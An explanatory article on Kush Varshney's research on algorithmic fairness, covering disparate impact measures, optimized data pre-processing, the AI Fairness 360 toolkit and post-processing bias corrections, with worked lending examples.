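# Kush Varshney's research on algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation

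## Varshney's fairness work and the measures it uses

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether machine-learning models that help decide things such as who gets a loan, a job or bail treat some groups worse than others, and how to correct the models that do. Kush R. Varshney, a researcher at IBM, has published on both questions since 2017, nearly always with co-authors.

Varshney trained as an electrical engineer and leaned towards signal processing, the mathematics of extracting information from noisy measurements. Varshney's curriculum vitae (2026) lists a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2010, a post at IBM Research from April of that year, and, since April 2024, the title of IBM Fellow, the company's top technical rank. IBM (2026) counted 74 active Fellows in March 2026.

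Varshney's fairness work grew out of applied projects. In an interview for Humans of AI's *Pioneering AI Fairness and Decolonial Perspectives with Kush Varshney*, Varshney recalls joining a group under Aleksandra Mojsilović that made predictions about employees, to help firms manage them better, and about the healthcare system. The group realized that such predictions have "a big, consequential effect" on people's lives, and moved into fairness, explainability and robustness. Varshney's publication list fits this account, with papers on employees likely to quit (2012), employees' expertise (2014) and risk in health-insurance markets (2015). When IBM (2024) announced the fellowship, Varshney described learning from those projects that "accurate predictions aren't enough".

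Varshney's main work on fairness begins in 2017 with optimized pre-processing, a method for transforming training data by Flavio Calmon, Dennis Wei, Varshney and others. In 2018 a team of eighteen at IBM released AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit, and in 2019 Pranay Lohia, Varshney and others published a method for correcting a trained model's outputs. In 2020 Sanghamitra Dutta, Varshney and others published a paper on whether making a model fairer makes it less accurate, and Mahoney, Varshney and Hind published *AI Fairness*, a booklet for business readers. Varshney's own 2022 book, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, treats fairness as one part of a model's reliability.

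### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Fairness researchers took two terms from US law. Disparate treatment is the explicit use of a protected attribute in a decision. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, gender, caste or religion, on which the decision should not discriminate. Disparate impact is a markedly different outcome for different groups, even when the decision-maker does not use the protected attribute. *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of redlining, in which American lenders denied mortgages in ZIP codes where mostly minorities lived. Redlining could be deliberate, but the doctrine of disparate impact applies in many situations regardless of intent.

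A bank can avoid disparate treatment by deleting the race column from its data, but this does not remove disparate impact. Suppose that 80 of every 100 applicants from group B live in the north of a town and 80 of every 100 from group A live in the south, and that a lender approves one in three northern applicants and two in three southern applicants. The lender never learns who belongs to which group, but still approves 40% of group B and 60% of group A because address is a proxy for group. Course notes from Dalhousie University, *Algorithmic bias & fairness frames*, list other proxies in a loan file, such as the name of a school or the years at a current address. The notes also say that if loan officers used to approve the groups at different rates, a model fitted to their decisions will learn the pattern.

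Calmon and colleagues warn that deleting the record of each person's group may even conceal indirect discrimination. Without that record, nobody can compare approval rates by group.

Varshney's (2020) slides, *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, trace data from what one would like to know (say, a person's ability to repay) to what one can observe (a credit score), then to the raw data and finally to the prepared file. Social bias enters at the first step, through measurement. Population bias enters through sampling, and whoever cleans and recodes the file may add more bias. Deleting a column changes the prepared file, so it cannot undo bias that entered earlier.

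Correcting disparate impact usually requires knowing the protected attribute, but a model that uses the attribute may itself count as disparate treatment. Calmon and colleagues concede that this applies to some models trained with their method, and defend those models on the grounds that their purpose is to reduce disparate impact.

### Measures of group fairness

Group fairness means similar outcomes or error rates across groups. Measuring it requires specifying an advantaged group, a disadvantaged group and a favourable outcome, such as approval for a loan applicant, or extra care for a patient in the health-insurance example that opens the fairness chapter of Varshney's book, Manning's *Fairness*. A hypothetical lender with 200 applicants can show how the measures work.

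| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 50 |
| Approved, would repay | 45 | 30 |
| Approved, would not repay | 15 | 10 |
| All approved | 60 | 40 |

Write D for the protected attribute and Ŷ = 1 for an approval. The statistical parity difference is the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes minus the advantaged group's:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | D = B) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | D = A) = 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20

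A difference of zero means parity, and a negative value means the advantaged group does better. The disparate impact ratio divides the same two rates (0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67), so parity is 1. When favourable outcomes are rare, the difference can be close to zero even though the ratio is far from 1. For example, approval rates of 1% and 2% give a difference of −0.01 but a ratio of 0.5.

The customary threshold for the ratio is 80%, known as the 80% rule. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, a hiring rate below 80% of another group's is sometimes evidence of adverse impact. The invented lender's ratio of 0.67 falls below this threshold. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, so applying it to loans extends it beyond its original use in employment.

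The 0.8 cut-off now has weak official backing. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination. The government removed references to the guidelines from its own personnel regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In lending, a federal rule in effect since July 21 removes disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Two organisations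 sued over that rule on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The cut-off was always a convention, and the ratio itself is arithmetic, so its meaning doesn't depend on what the courts decide.

Unlike the difference and the ratio, the average odds difference depends on whether applicants would have repaid. The true positive rate is the lender's approval rate among applicants who would repay, which is 45/50 = 0.9 in group A and 30/50 = 0.6 in group B. The false positive rate is the approval rate among applicants who would not repay, which is 15/50 = 0.3 in group A and 10/50 = 0.2 in group B. Subtracting group A's rates from group B's gives −0.3 and −0.1, and the average odds difference is their mean, −0.2.

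The average odds difference equals the statistical parity difference in this example because exactly half of each group would repay, which makes a group's approval rate the average of its true and false positive rates. If only 30 people in group B could repay and the lender predicted repayment perfectly, it would approve 50 people from A and 30 from B. The average odds difference would be 0, but the statistical parity difference would still be −0.2 and the ratio of approval rates would be 0.6. Whether this lender discriminates depends on the measure, and the choice of measure depends on a judgement about whether the gap in repayment is simply a fact about the applicants or the result of earlier unfairness that a lender ought not to pass on.

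Averages can also hide disparities. If the original lender instead approved 30 people from group B who would repay and 30 who would not, the true positive rates would differ by −0.3 and the false positive rates by +0.3, which cancel. All three measures would indicate perfect parity, even though the lender would turn away 20 creditworthy people from group B and 5 from group A. The difference in true positive rates alone, known as the equal opportunity difference, would reveal this disparity.

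The average odds difference is hard to use in practice because a lender seldom learns whether its rejected applicants would have repaid. The other two measures need only the decisions, and one can even compute them from the outcomes in a training file before there is a model. Calmon and colleagues, whose method works on the data, therefore treat error rates as less relevant and focus on similar outcomes across groups.

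### Individual fairness

Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly, whatever their group. The idea goes back to a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. Applying it requires first deciding what makes two people similar. One measure, consistency, compares each person's outcome with the average outcome of the people whose records most resemble theirs. Varshney's book also discusses counterfactual fairness, under which a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group.

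Individual fairness can conflict with group fairness. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a credit score of 600 or more, and that this includes the 60 applicants from group A and the 40 from group B. If similarity means having the same score, this rule is individually fair because it treats similar applicants alike, but the statistical parity difference is still −0.2. The lender could remove the gap by lowering the cut-off for group B until 60 of its members pass, say to 560. The difference would then be 0, but an applicant with a score of 580 would get a loan in group B and not in group A.

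*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle, because they reflect the same moral and political concerns and differ in how people apply them. The example gives this some support, since the apparent conflict comes largely from a fault in the credit score. Half of each group would repay, yet a person who would repay has a 90% chance of approval in group A and a 60% chance in group B. If similarity means ability to repay, the single cut-off was already treating similar people differently. A lower cut-off for group B can then serve both kinds of fairness, provided enough of the extra loans go to people who would repay.

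This solution is harder to find when the groups actually differ in repayment. The lender with perfect foresight could equalise its approval rates only by lending to people who will default or refusing people who would repay. Someone who still wanted equal rates would have to base the argument on the causes of the difference, and no fairness measure includes those causes.

### Three places to intervene

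A team that finds a fairness gap can change the training data, the learning algorithm or the model's outputs. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) bases this choice on what the team can access.

Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by editing records or giving some of them more weight. It requires permission to alter the data but not access to the learning algorithm. Calmon and colleagues prefer it because it works with any kind of model and because an organisation can build it into the way it releases data to others.

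In-processing changes the learning algorithm. A developer might add a term to the quantity the algorithm minimises that penalises predictions for depending on the protected attribute. Only someone who controls the training can do this, so a bank that buys its scoring model from a vendor cannot.

That bank can still use post-processing, which changes the model's outputs, for example by turning some refusals near the cut-off into approvals. It works on a black-box model and needs no retraining. But the rule for changing an output often depends on the person's group, so the bank must know the group when it makes the decision and openly act on it. This is the plainest example of the tension between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

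In his slides, Varshney puts all three in the modelling stage of a project. Problem specification comes well before modelling, and there he asks whether the problem is the right one to solve and whether solving it will cause any injustice.

### The Adult and COMPAS data

Two public datasets recur in tests of these methods. One is UCI Adult, a set of census records from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Bellamy and colleagues use 45,222 of these records. In their worked example, which treats high income as the favourable outcome, the statistical parity difference between women and men is −0.1974.

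COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another offence. The COMPAS dataset comes from a 2016 investigation of the tool by the news organisation ProPublica. Bellamy and colleagues use 6,167 records from it and treat no new offence as the favourable outcome.

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, argued publicly over whether the tool was biased, which Bellamy and colleagues see as a dispute over which measure is right. ProPublica cited error rates. Among defendants who reoffended, COMPAS had wrongly predicted that 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of Black defendants would not, according to the University of Toronto slides. Northpointe appealed to predictive parity, which holds when a given prediction comes true equally often in each group.

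Both sides of such an argument can have their numbers right. The invented lender satisfies predictive parity for its approvals: 45 of 60 approved applicants repay in group A and 30 of 40 in group B, which is 75% each time. Its error rates are unequal all the same. This lender could put that right without giving up predictive parity, by approving 45 and 15 people in group B as well, because the groups are equally likely to repay. When they are not, there is an obstacle, which Alexandra Chouldechova described in 2016. Let p be the share of a group that would repay and v the share of its approved applicants who do. Then

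false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × true positive rate

If v and the true positive rate are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the lender never approves anyone who defaults.

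## Changing the training data: optimized pre-processing

Chouldechova's obstacle concerns error rates, which exist only after a model has made predictions. Flavio Calmon, Dennis Wei, Bhanukiran Vinzamuri, Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy and Varshney worked on the training data instead. *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) in December 2017, describes a way to change that data so that outcomes depend less on the protected attribute while each person's record stays close to the original.

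Other researchers had already reweighted or edited training data to reduce discrimination. The new idea was to write the task as one optimization problem, with explicit limits on discrimination and on how much any individual's data could change.

### The optimization problem

A record has a protected attribute D, other features X and an outcome Y with two possible values. The features must take finitely many values, so ages become age bands. The method leaves D alone and replaces X and Y with new values, X̂ and Ŷ, which it draws at random. (Ŷ is now the outcome in the rewritten file, not a model's decision.) The unknown in the problem is the table of probabilities for these draws:

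p(x̂, ŷ | d, x, y)

For a person in group d with features x and outcome y, this is the chance that the new record will have features x̂ and outcome ŷ. The best table is the one that minimizes

Δ(p(X̂, Ŷ), p(X, Y))

subject to two limits. For every pair of groups d₁ and d₂, and for both outcomes y,

J(p(Ŷ = y | d₁), p(Ŷ = y | d₂)) ≤ ε, where J(p, q) = |p/q − 1|

and for every possible record (d, x, y),

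E[δ((x, y), (X̂, Ŷ)) | d, x, y] ≤ c

The quantity Δ measures how much the overall distribution of features and outcomes has changed. Calmon and colleagues keep it small so that a model fitted to the transformed data learns roughly what it would have learned from the original data. In the conference paper's experiments, Δ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each combination of features and outcome.

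The number ε sets the limit on discrimination. The limit applies in both directions, so when ε = 0.1, no group's rate may be more than 1.1 times another's, and the disparate impact ratio is at least 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. A ratio of 0.8, the threshold in the 80% rule, corresponds to ε = 0.25. If D combines race and gender, the limit covers every combination of the two, although legal tests tend to cover one attribute at a time. Calmon and colleagues warn that J can be too strict when an outcome is rare.

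The distortion function δ is the penalty that the user assigns to changing one record into another. The expected distortion for a person's record can be at most c, which the user can set separately for each kind of record.

### What the distortion limit prevents

Without the limit on distortion, replacing each person's record with a random draw from the whole population would solve the problem perfectly. The overall distribution would not change, so Δ = 0, and every group would have the same distribution of outcomes, so J = 0. But an applicant who has never missed a payment could be given a stranger's defaults. The method also alters the records of new applicants, so the model would score people on data that had nothing to do with them.

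The limit has to hold for each possible record separately. A limit on the average distortion across the population would allow drastic changes to unusual people's records, which are too few to move the average much. A user can also protect some records completely by setting c = 0 for them, or rule out a particular change by giving it an infinite distortion value. If every distortion value is either 0 or 1, the expected distortion is the probability of an undesirable change.

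### Why the problem is convex

In a convex problem, a solution that no small adjustment can improve is the best solution overall, so standard software can find it. This problem is convex because the relevant quantities are all weighted sums of the unknown probabilities. The new outcome rate in group d, for instance, is

p(ŷ | d) = Σ p(x, y | d) · p(x̂, ŷ | d, x, y)

with the sum running over x, y and x̂. The weights p(x, y | d) come from the original file and stay fixed. The new overall distribution and the expected distortion are weighted sums of the same kind.

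The limit on discrimination looks less tractable because it contains a ratio, but J(p, q) ≤ ε is equivalent to

(1 − ε)q ≤ p ≤ (1 + ε)q

which is a pair of linear inequalities. The limits therefore enclose a region with flat sides. All that remains is to choose a Δ that is convex in the new distribution, and total variation is one such measure.

### From training data to new cases

To prepare the training data, a user estimates the distribution of (D, X, Y) by counting records, solves the optimization problem, and draws a new X̂ and Ŷ for each person. The user then trains a classifier on the transformed data.

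A new applicant has features but no outcome yet. The method therefore averages over the outcomes the applicant might have:

p(x̂ | d, x) = Σ p(x̂, ŷ | d, x, y) · p(y | d, x)

with the sum running over y and ŷ. It draws X̂ from this distribution and passes X̂ and D to the model. A bank that used the method would thus randomly alter applicants' features before scoring them, and the same person could apply twice and get two different scores.

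The limit on discrimination carries over to the model's predictions if the model fits the new file well and is allowed to use D. If the law forbids the model to use D, the guarantee no longer follows. In their April 2017 preprint, Calmon and colleagues show that it would still hold if Ŷ depended on D only through X̂, but adding that requirement makes the problem non-convex. They suggest two ways around this. One is to change only the features and keep their original relation to the outcomes, but the problem may then have no solution. The other is to solve for each half of the mapping in turn, which may give a solution that is not the best.

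### When the two limits conflict

Reducing discrimination generally requires distorting the data more. Two of the four anonymous NIPS referees for *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017) objected that a user may therefore find no mapping that satisfies the limits on both discrimination and distortion.

An invented file with two equally large groups shows how this happens. Group A has an approval rate of 60% and group B one of 40%, and ε is 0.1. Only outcomes may change, and each change costs 1, so c is the highest probability with which anyone's outcome may flip. At c = 0.10 the mapping can turn at most a tenth of group A's approvals into refusals and a tenth of group B's refusals into approvals. That brings the rates to 54% and 46%. Their ratio is 1.17, which is above the permitted 1.1, so there is no solution. The smallest workable c satisfies

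0.6(1 − c) = 1.1 × (0.4 + 0.6c)

which gives c ≈ 0.127 and approval rates of 52.4% and 47.6%. A user who insisted on c = 0.10 would have to raise ε to about 0.174.

If the file contains only groups and outcomes, Δ is zero at this solution because half of all applicants are still approved. But about one person in thirteen has a different outcome than before, so a small Δ is no evidence that the mapping has left individuals' outcomes unchanged.

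Calmon and colleagues met the same conflict in real data. In the preprint they set c = 0.25 on the COMPAS file and found no solution at around ε = 0.2. Black men had the highest recorded reoffending rate in that file, 59.3%, and white women the lowest, 36.7%. If the mapping could erase a quarter of the recorded reoffences among Black men, their rate would fall to 44.5%, or 1.21 times the rate for white women, which is about where the solutions stop. (The preprint states a cost of 2 for erasing a reoffence, which would allow the mapping to erase only an eighth of them. The results fit a cost of 1 better.)

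The published paper mentions the problem in one sentence and refers to an illustration in its supplement. It gives no rule for telling in advance which limits are compatible. Calmon and colleagues explain in a tutorial handout of the same title that the software checks whether a solution exists before going further. One referee asked whether a failure reveals anything about the dataset. In the invented example it does, since the smallest workable c shows how much rewriting is needed to bring the groups within a tenth of each other.

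### The experiments

Calmon and colleagues tested the method on 7,214 COMPAS records and 32,561 Adult records, with ε at 0.05 and 0.1. For COMPAS, the protected attribute was race, and the features were charge severity, number of prior crimes and age category. For Adult, the protected attribute was gender, and the features were age in decades and education in years.

They wrote a different distortion rule for each dataset. The COMPAS rule put a price on each change:

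| Change to a COMPAS record | Cost |
|---|---|
| Age or prior crimes, to the next category | 1 |
| Charge, between misdemeanour and felony | 2 |
| Outcome, from reoffended to did not reoffend | 2 |
| Age or prior crimes, by more than one category | 10,000 |
| Outcome, from did not reoffend to reoffended | 10,000 |

The penalties for changes to the features were squared and summed, and c was 0.4 for Black defendants and 0.3 for white defendants. The Adult rule instead limited the probability of certain changes. The mapping could lower a person's income with probability at most 0.1, provided age stayed the same and education rose by no more than a year. It could shift age by a decade with probability at most 0.05, with the same condition on education. Larger shifts in age, larger increases in education and any decrease in education had probability zero.

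The team trained two kinds of classifier, logistic regression and random forests (which combine many decision trees). They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four. They measured discrimination as the largest J between the groups' average predictions. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

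They compared their method with training on the original data, training without the protected attribute, and an earlier method called learning fair representations (LFR). Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, describe each person by probabilities of belonging to a set of prototypes, which are artificial points among the real records. The closer a person is to a prototype, the higher the probability. LFR chooses the prototypes and a prediction for each one by minimizing

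L = A_z · L_z + A_x · L_x + A_y · L_y

Here L_z is the difference between the groups' average probabilities for the prototypes, L_x is the error in reconstructing the original features, and L_y is the prediction error. The weights A_z, A_x and A_y set how much each term counts. A user of LFR cannot tell from a weight how much discrimination will remain, whereas ε limits it directly.

On COMPAS, both classifiers discriminated substantially when trained on the original data. Dropping race reduced discrimination somewhat with almost no loss of accuracy, but much of the discrimination remained because other features acted as proxies for race. Optimized pre-processing brought discrimination close to the targets but lowered the AUC more than LFR did. Calmon and colleagues suggest that LFR has an advantage because it can search freely among representations, while their mapping has to keep the original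 variables and stay within the distortion limits.

On Adult, dropping gender reduced discrimination considerably, and optimized pre-processing reduced it further towards the targets, again with a loss of AUC. LFR achieved only a small reduction at its recommended settings, partly because Zemel and colleagues measured discrimination by the difference between the groups' rates, while Calmon and colleagues used the ratio, which can be large even when the difference is small.

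The conference paper's abstract describes the loss of accuracy as small, but one referee thought it was significant on both datasets and much larger than the gap between a simple model and a random forest. The paper reports the results only in plots, whose scales imply that AUC fell by less than 0.08, which could still matter to a lender or a court. Both assessments are based on accuracy measured against the original outcomes, which may be biased.

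### What the mapping changed

The preprint shows what happened to the COMPAS records when race and gender were both protected, with ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5.

| Group | Reoffending rate before | Reoffending rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |

Because the rule made it almost impossible to add a reoffence, the mapping could equalize the groups only by removing reoffences. It removed nearly a third of those recorded for Black men. It also moved some young men into the middle age category, which raised the reoffending rate among middle-aged white men with one to three prior crimes. In the Adult data, the mapping raised the share of high earners most among well-educated older women and younger women with eight years of education.

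Changing a past loan decision may correct a lender's prejudice, but the COMPAS outcome is supposed to record something the defendant did. Erasing that record is easier to defend if the data reflect unequal policing as well as unequal offending, and the optimization cannot determine whether they do. Calmon and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of technical feasibility and decline to comment on the social considerations.

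In *Reducing discrimination in AI with new methodology* (2017), Varshney identifies two limitations of the method. Fairness includes distributive and restorative justice, which are harder to express mathematically than equal treatment in a decision. Also, so many people handle the data that they can forget the data points represent actual people. Varshney therefore regards the method as one component of a larger system that people could audit from end to end.

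### Other objections from the referees

Someone has to invent the distortion rules for every dataset. One referee called this both a limitation and a strength, since experts can adapt the rules to the application, and asked for guidelines or default choices. Another asked how sensitive the results were to the rules. Calmon and colleagues reply only that they picked values that seemed reasonable for a demonstration, did not tune them to improve the results, and expect practitioners to set their own. That leaves the question of sensitivity open, which matters because the rule against adding reoffences largely determined how the COMPAS data changed.

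A referee also worried about rare but extreme changes. The limit applies to expected distortion, so with c = 0.4 a change with a distortion of 10 can still happen to one person in 25, who might be a well-qualified loan applicant. The paper handles this well by letting the user assign infinite distortion to such a change. The COMPAS penalty of 10,000 is nearly a ban, since it allows a penalized change at most once in 25,000 draws, and the Adult rule bans the largest changes outright. But each ban leaves fewer ways to reduce discrimination and makes it more likely that no solution exists.

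Another referee saw no evidence that the method ensures individual fairness. The paper bases this claim on the distortion limit, but that limit compares a person's new record with their old one, not with another person's. Two applicants with identical records can still receive different random changes, and therefore different decisions.

Three referees criticized the comparison with LFR because the team had not tuned LFR. One of them thought that LFR beat the new method outright on COMPAS. Calmon and colleagues wrote their own version of LFR because no code was available, and they used the weights that Zemel and colleagues recommend. They report that reasonable variations in the weights made little difference, but that other weights could reduce discrimination on Adult and lower AUC substantially. They "do not claim that our method outperforms LFR", and the experiments do not show that it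 does. The experiments also include no in-processing or post-processing methods, which one referee regretted.

The hardest objection to answer concerns the amount of data. The method estimates the distribution of records from a sample of n people, and its guarantees hold only approximately for anyone outside the sample. Let m be the number of possible records, that is, of combinations of D, X and Y. With probability 1 − β, discrimination and Δ exceed their values in the sample by at most an amount of order

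√[(m/n) · log(1 + n/m) + (1/n) · log(1/β)]

The preprint's version of this bound treated m as a constant and left it out of the formula. A referee objected that m was the most important term, and the published version includes it. Ten binary features with a binary D and a binary Y give m = 2¹² = 4,096, so the Adult file would have only about eight people for each possible record. Each further binary feature doubles m, and n has to double too to keep the bound from growing. Calmon and colleagues acknowledge that when m is large, the user may first have to reduce the number of features or categories.

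The method also becomes harder to compute as features are added, because the optimization needs variables for every possible record. The published experiments took minutes on a laptop, but they used only two or three features. In *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias* (2019), Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi found the method infeasible on a version of COMPAS with 19 attributes, which allows about 140 billion different records.

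### The 2018 journal version

*Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2018), a longer account in a signal-processing journal, includes a result that had appeared in the preprint but not in the ten pages of the conference paper. The result connects discrimination to estimation, the statistical problem of inferring an unknown quantity from data. Suppose someone tries to guess a person's group from the person's outcome alone. The advantage is the best achievable chance of guessing correctly, divided by the chance of being right by always naming the largest group. If the advantage exceeds 1 + ε, then for any common outcome rates chosen as a target, at least one group deviates from them by a proportion greater than ε.

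In the invented file with approval rates of 60% and 40%, the best way to guess someone's group from the outcome is to guess A for an approval and B for a refusal. This is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the same group, so the advantage is 1.2. After the mapping with c ≈ 0.127, the same strategy is right 52.4% of the time and the advantage falls to about 1.05. An auditor could therefore look for discrimination by trying to predict people's groups from their outcomes. The result applies only to guesses based on the outcome alone, so an address or a school in the rewritten file may still reveal someone's group.

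## AI Fairness 360 and the correction of trained models

Optimized pre-processing helps only organisations that can change their training data and then train a model on the result. AI Fairness 360, which IBM released in 2018, includes it with eight other methods, some of which work on models that are already trained. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* describes the toolkit as a summer project meant to bring methods from research papers to the people who build and deploy models.

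### Loading, measuring and correcting

A user loads a table and specifies the outcome column, the favourable outcome, the protected attribute column and the advantaged group. Seven datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, come ready to load. The user can then measure bias, apply a correction and measure again. Every correction produces a new dataset with a link to the previous version, so an auditor can trace the changes.

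Bellamy and colleagues demonstrate this on Adult with reweighing, a 2012 method by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. Reweighing leaves the records alone and gives each combination of group and outcome its own weight:

weight = (group's share of the file × outcome's share of the file) / combination's share of the file

A dataset might have two groups of equal size, with approval rates of 60% in group A and 40% in group B. An approval in group B gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25, and an approval in group A gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 0.83. The two weights are swapped for refusals, which makes the weighted approval rate 50% in both groups.

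In the demonstration, weighting the records changed the statistical parity difference between women and men in the test records from −0.2021 to −0.0119. The weights depend on the recorded outcomes, so a value near zero is almost automatic. A lender would need a separate test to learn how fair a model's predictions are after training on the weighted records.

At release, AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) had 71 metrics and nine correction algorithms, of which four were for pre-processing, two for in-processing and three for post-processing. The current README lists 15 correction methods, and the documentation adds one for ranked lists of candidates. The README lists the metrics by family and gives no total.

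Bellamy and colleagues wanted many metrics because no single one suits every context. But early designs of a web demonstration asked people to pick a dataset, one or two protected attributes and one of up to five metrics. When the team tried these designs out, even people familiar with AI felt overwhelmed, so the team cut the first step to a choice among three datasets. The README still warns that choosing metrics and algorithms may be confusing, and refers users to separate guidance.

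### The developers' comparison of nine methods

Bellamy and colleagues also ran all nine algorithms on Adult, COMPAS and the German Credit dataset, which labels 1,000 people as having good or bad credit. They repeated each test on 25 random splits of the data. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of favourable cases and the share of unfavourable cases that a model gets right, so guessing scores 50%.

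Reject option classification, a post-processing method, applies to people whose scores lie close to the cut-off, where the model is least certain. Within that range, it gives everyone in the disadvantaged group the favourable outcome and everyone in the advantaged group the unfavourable one. Equalized odds post-processing instead flips decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to equalize true and false positive rates across the groups.

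On Adult, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing and optimized pre-processing improved fairness considerably with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also made predictions much fairer, but accuracy fell significantly. The two methods based on equalized odds changed neither fairness nor accuracy much. Results on COMPAS were more mixed. The team recommends reweighing and reject option classification for that dataset and doesn't mention optimized pre-processing. Among the methods that change recorded outcomes or their weights, the gains were smallest on German Credit, possibly because the dataset is so small.

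The toolkit team found that optimized pre-processing reduces accuracy only slightly, but in the 2017 experiments it visibly lowered the AUC. The use of different metrics may partly explain the discrepancy. Balanced accuracy depends on a single cut-off, which the team tuned for each model, whereas AUC depends on the whole ranking.

The fairness measures also varied far more between random splits of the data than accuracy did, so a company that tests a correction on only one split could easily mistake a chance result for an improvement.

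The AI Fairness 360 team calls reject option classification a decent choice on average, "although it is brittle", for users who can only access a model's outputs. Varshney later co-developed two methods for correcting trained models that were intended to improve on it, but neither is in the toolkit's lists of algorithms.

### Switching the protected attribute

Post-processing can meet a group fairness target by changing the decision about almost anyone, because the target depends only on averages. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that chooses which decisions to change so as to help people whom the model treats differently because of their group. They presented the method at a signal-processing conference in 2019.

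The first step is to score each member of the disadvantaged group in a validation set twice, once as they are and once with the protected attribute switched. With D = 1 for the advantaged group and D = 0 for the disadvantaged one, the bias score of a person with features x is

b(x) = score(x, D = 1) − score(x, D = 0)

The method then marks everyone whose b exceeds a threshold τ, which it sets so that correcting the decisions for the marked people brings the disparate impact ratio into the range from 0.8 to 1.25. Next it trains a second, small model, the bias detector, to recognise marked people from their features. If the detector flags a new applicant from the disadvantaged group, they get the decision that the original model would have made for an otherwise identical member of the advantaged group, and all other applicants keep the original model's decision.

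Suppose the cut-off for a loan is 0.5 and τ is 0.08. An applicant from group B who scores 0.46 but would score 0.55 in group A has a bias score of 0.09, which exceeds τ, so the refusal becomes an approval. Another applicant from group B who scores 0.30 but would score 0.42 in group A has a larger bias score, 0.12, but is still refused because 0.42 is also below the cut-off.

A bank could skip the detector and score every applicant twice. Lohia and colleagues respond that there may be several protected attributes with many values, and that a company may have to pay for each score. They add that the threshold prevents overcompensation. That is a reason to use a threshold, but it doesn't justify the detector, because the bank could also compare an exact bias score with τ.

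The team tested the method on Adult and COMPAS, each with sex and then race as the protected attribute, and on German Credit with sex and then age. That makes six tasks, each with 25 random splits. The detector's balanced accuracy was above 85% on every task when the original model was a logistic regression, and at least about 80% when it was a random forest. The team then compared the full method with the toolkit's versions of reject option classification and equalized odds post-processing:

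- Individual bias, the share of people whose decision changes with the switch, was lowest under the new method on German Credit and COMPAS. Reject option classification did best on Adult, at a cost in accuracy. Both older methods sometimes made individual bias worse, which the new one never did.
- The disparate impact ratio always improved under the new method, but reject option classification improved it more in five of the six tasks.
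- Balanced accuracy stayed closest to the original model's under the new method, even though it was the only one of the three that needed no true outcomes for tuning.

The claim of superior performance therefore holds for the three measures combined, but a lender who cared only about the disparate impact ratio would choose reject option classification. The first measure also somewhat favours the new method, because it selects people by the same switch that the measure tests.

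A more basic limit is that the method corrects only a model's direct use of group membership, not its use of proxies. If a model never receives the protected attribute, switching it doesn't change the output, so every bias score is zero. A lender who decides by address, as in redlining, would pass the test with every applicant. The method also requires each applicant's group when the decision is made, which brings back the problem of disparate treatment.

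*Priority-based Post-Processing Bias Mitigation for Individual and Group Fairness* (2021) develops the same idea by first correcting decisions about the people who face the greatest unfairness. It reports that this method is faster than earlier ones and reaches fairness by changing fewer decisions.

Varshney calls one of the group's algorithms the first for bias mitigation in an enterprise-grade commercial product. He probably means the method by Lohia and colleagues, though this is unproven. Three IBM executives, Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, wrote in 2020 that IBM became the first vendor to address AI bias in a real product when it built its bias algorithms into Watson OpenScale, a service for monitoring models in use. Lohia and colleagues don't name a product, but they designed their method for customers who pay per score, and two of the six worked in IBM's Watson AI Platform group.

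### Removing the influence of training records

A company that still has its training data and access to its model's internals has another option. In *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) estimate how much each training record contributes to a fairness gap, then adjust the model as though the records that contribute most had been left out of training. The name comes from the jackknife, a statistical technique that leaves out one observation at a time to see how much the result changes. Retraining a large model for every omitted record would be impractical, so the method uses calculus to approximate the result.

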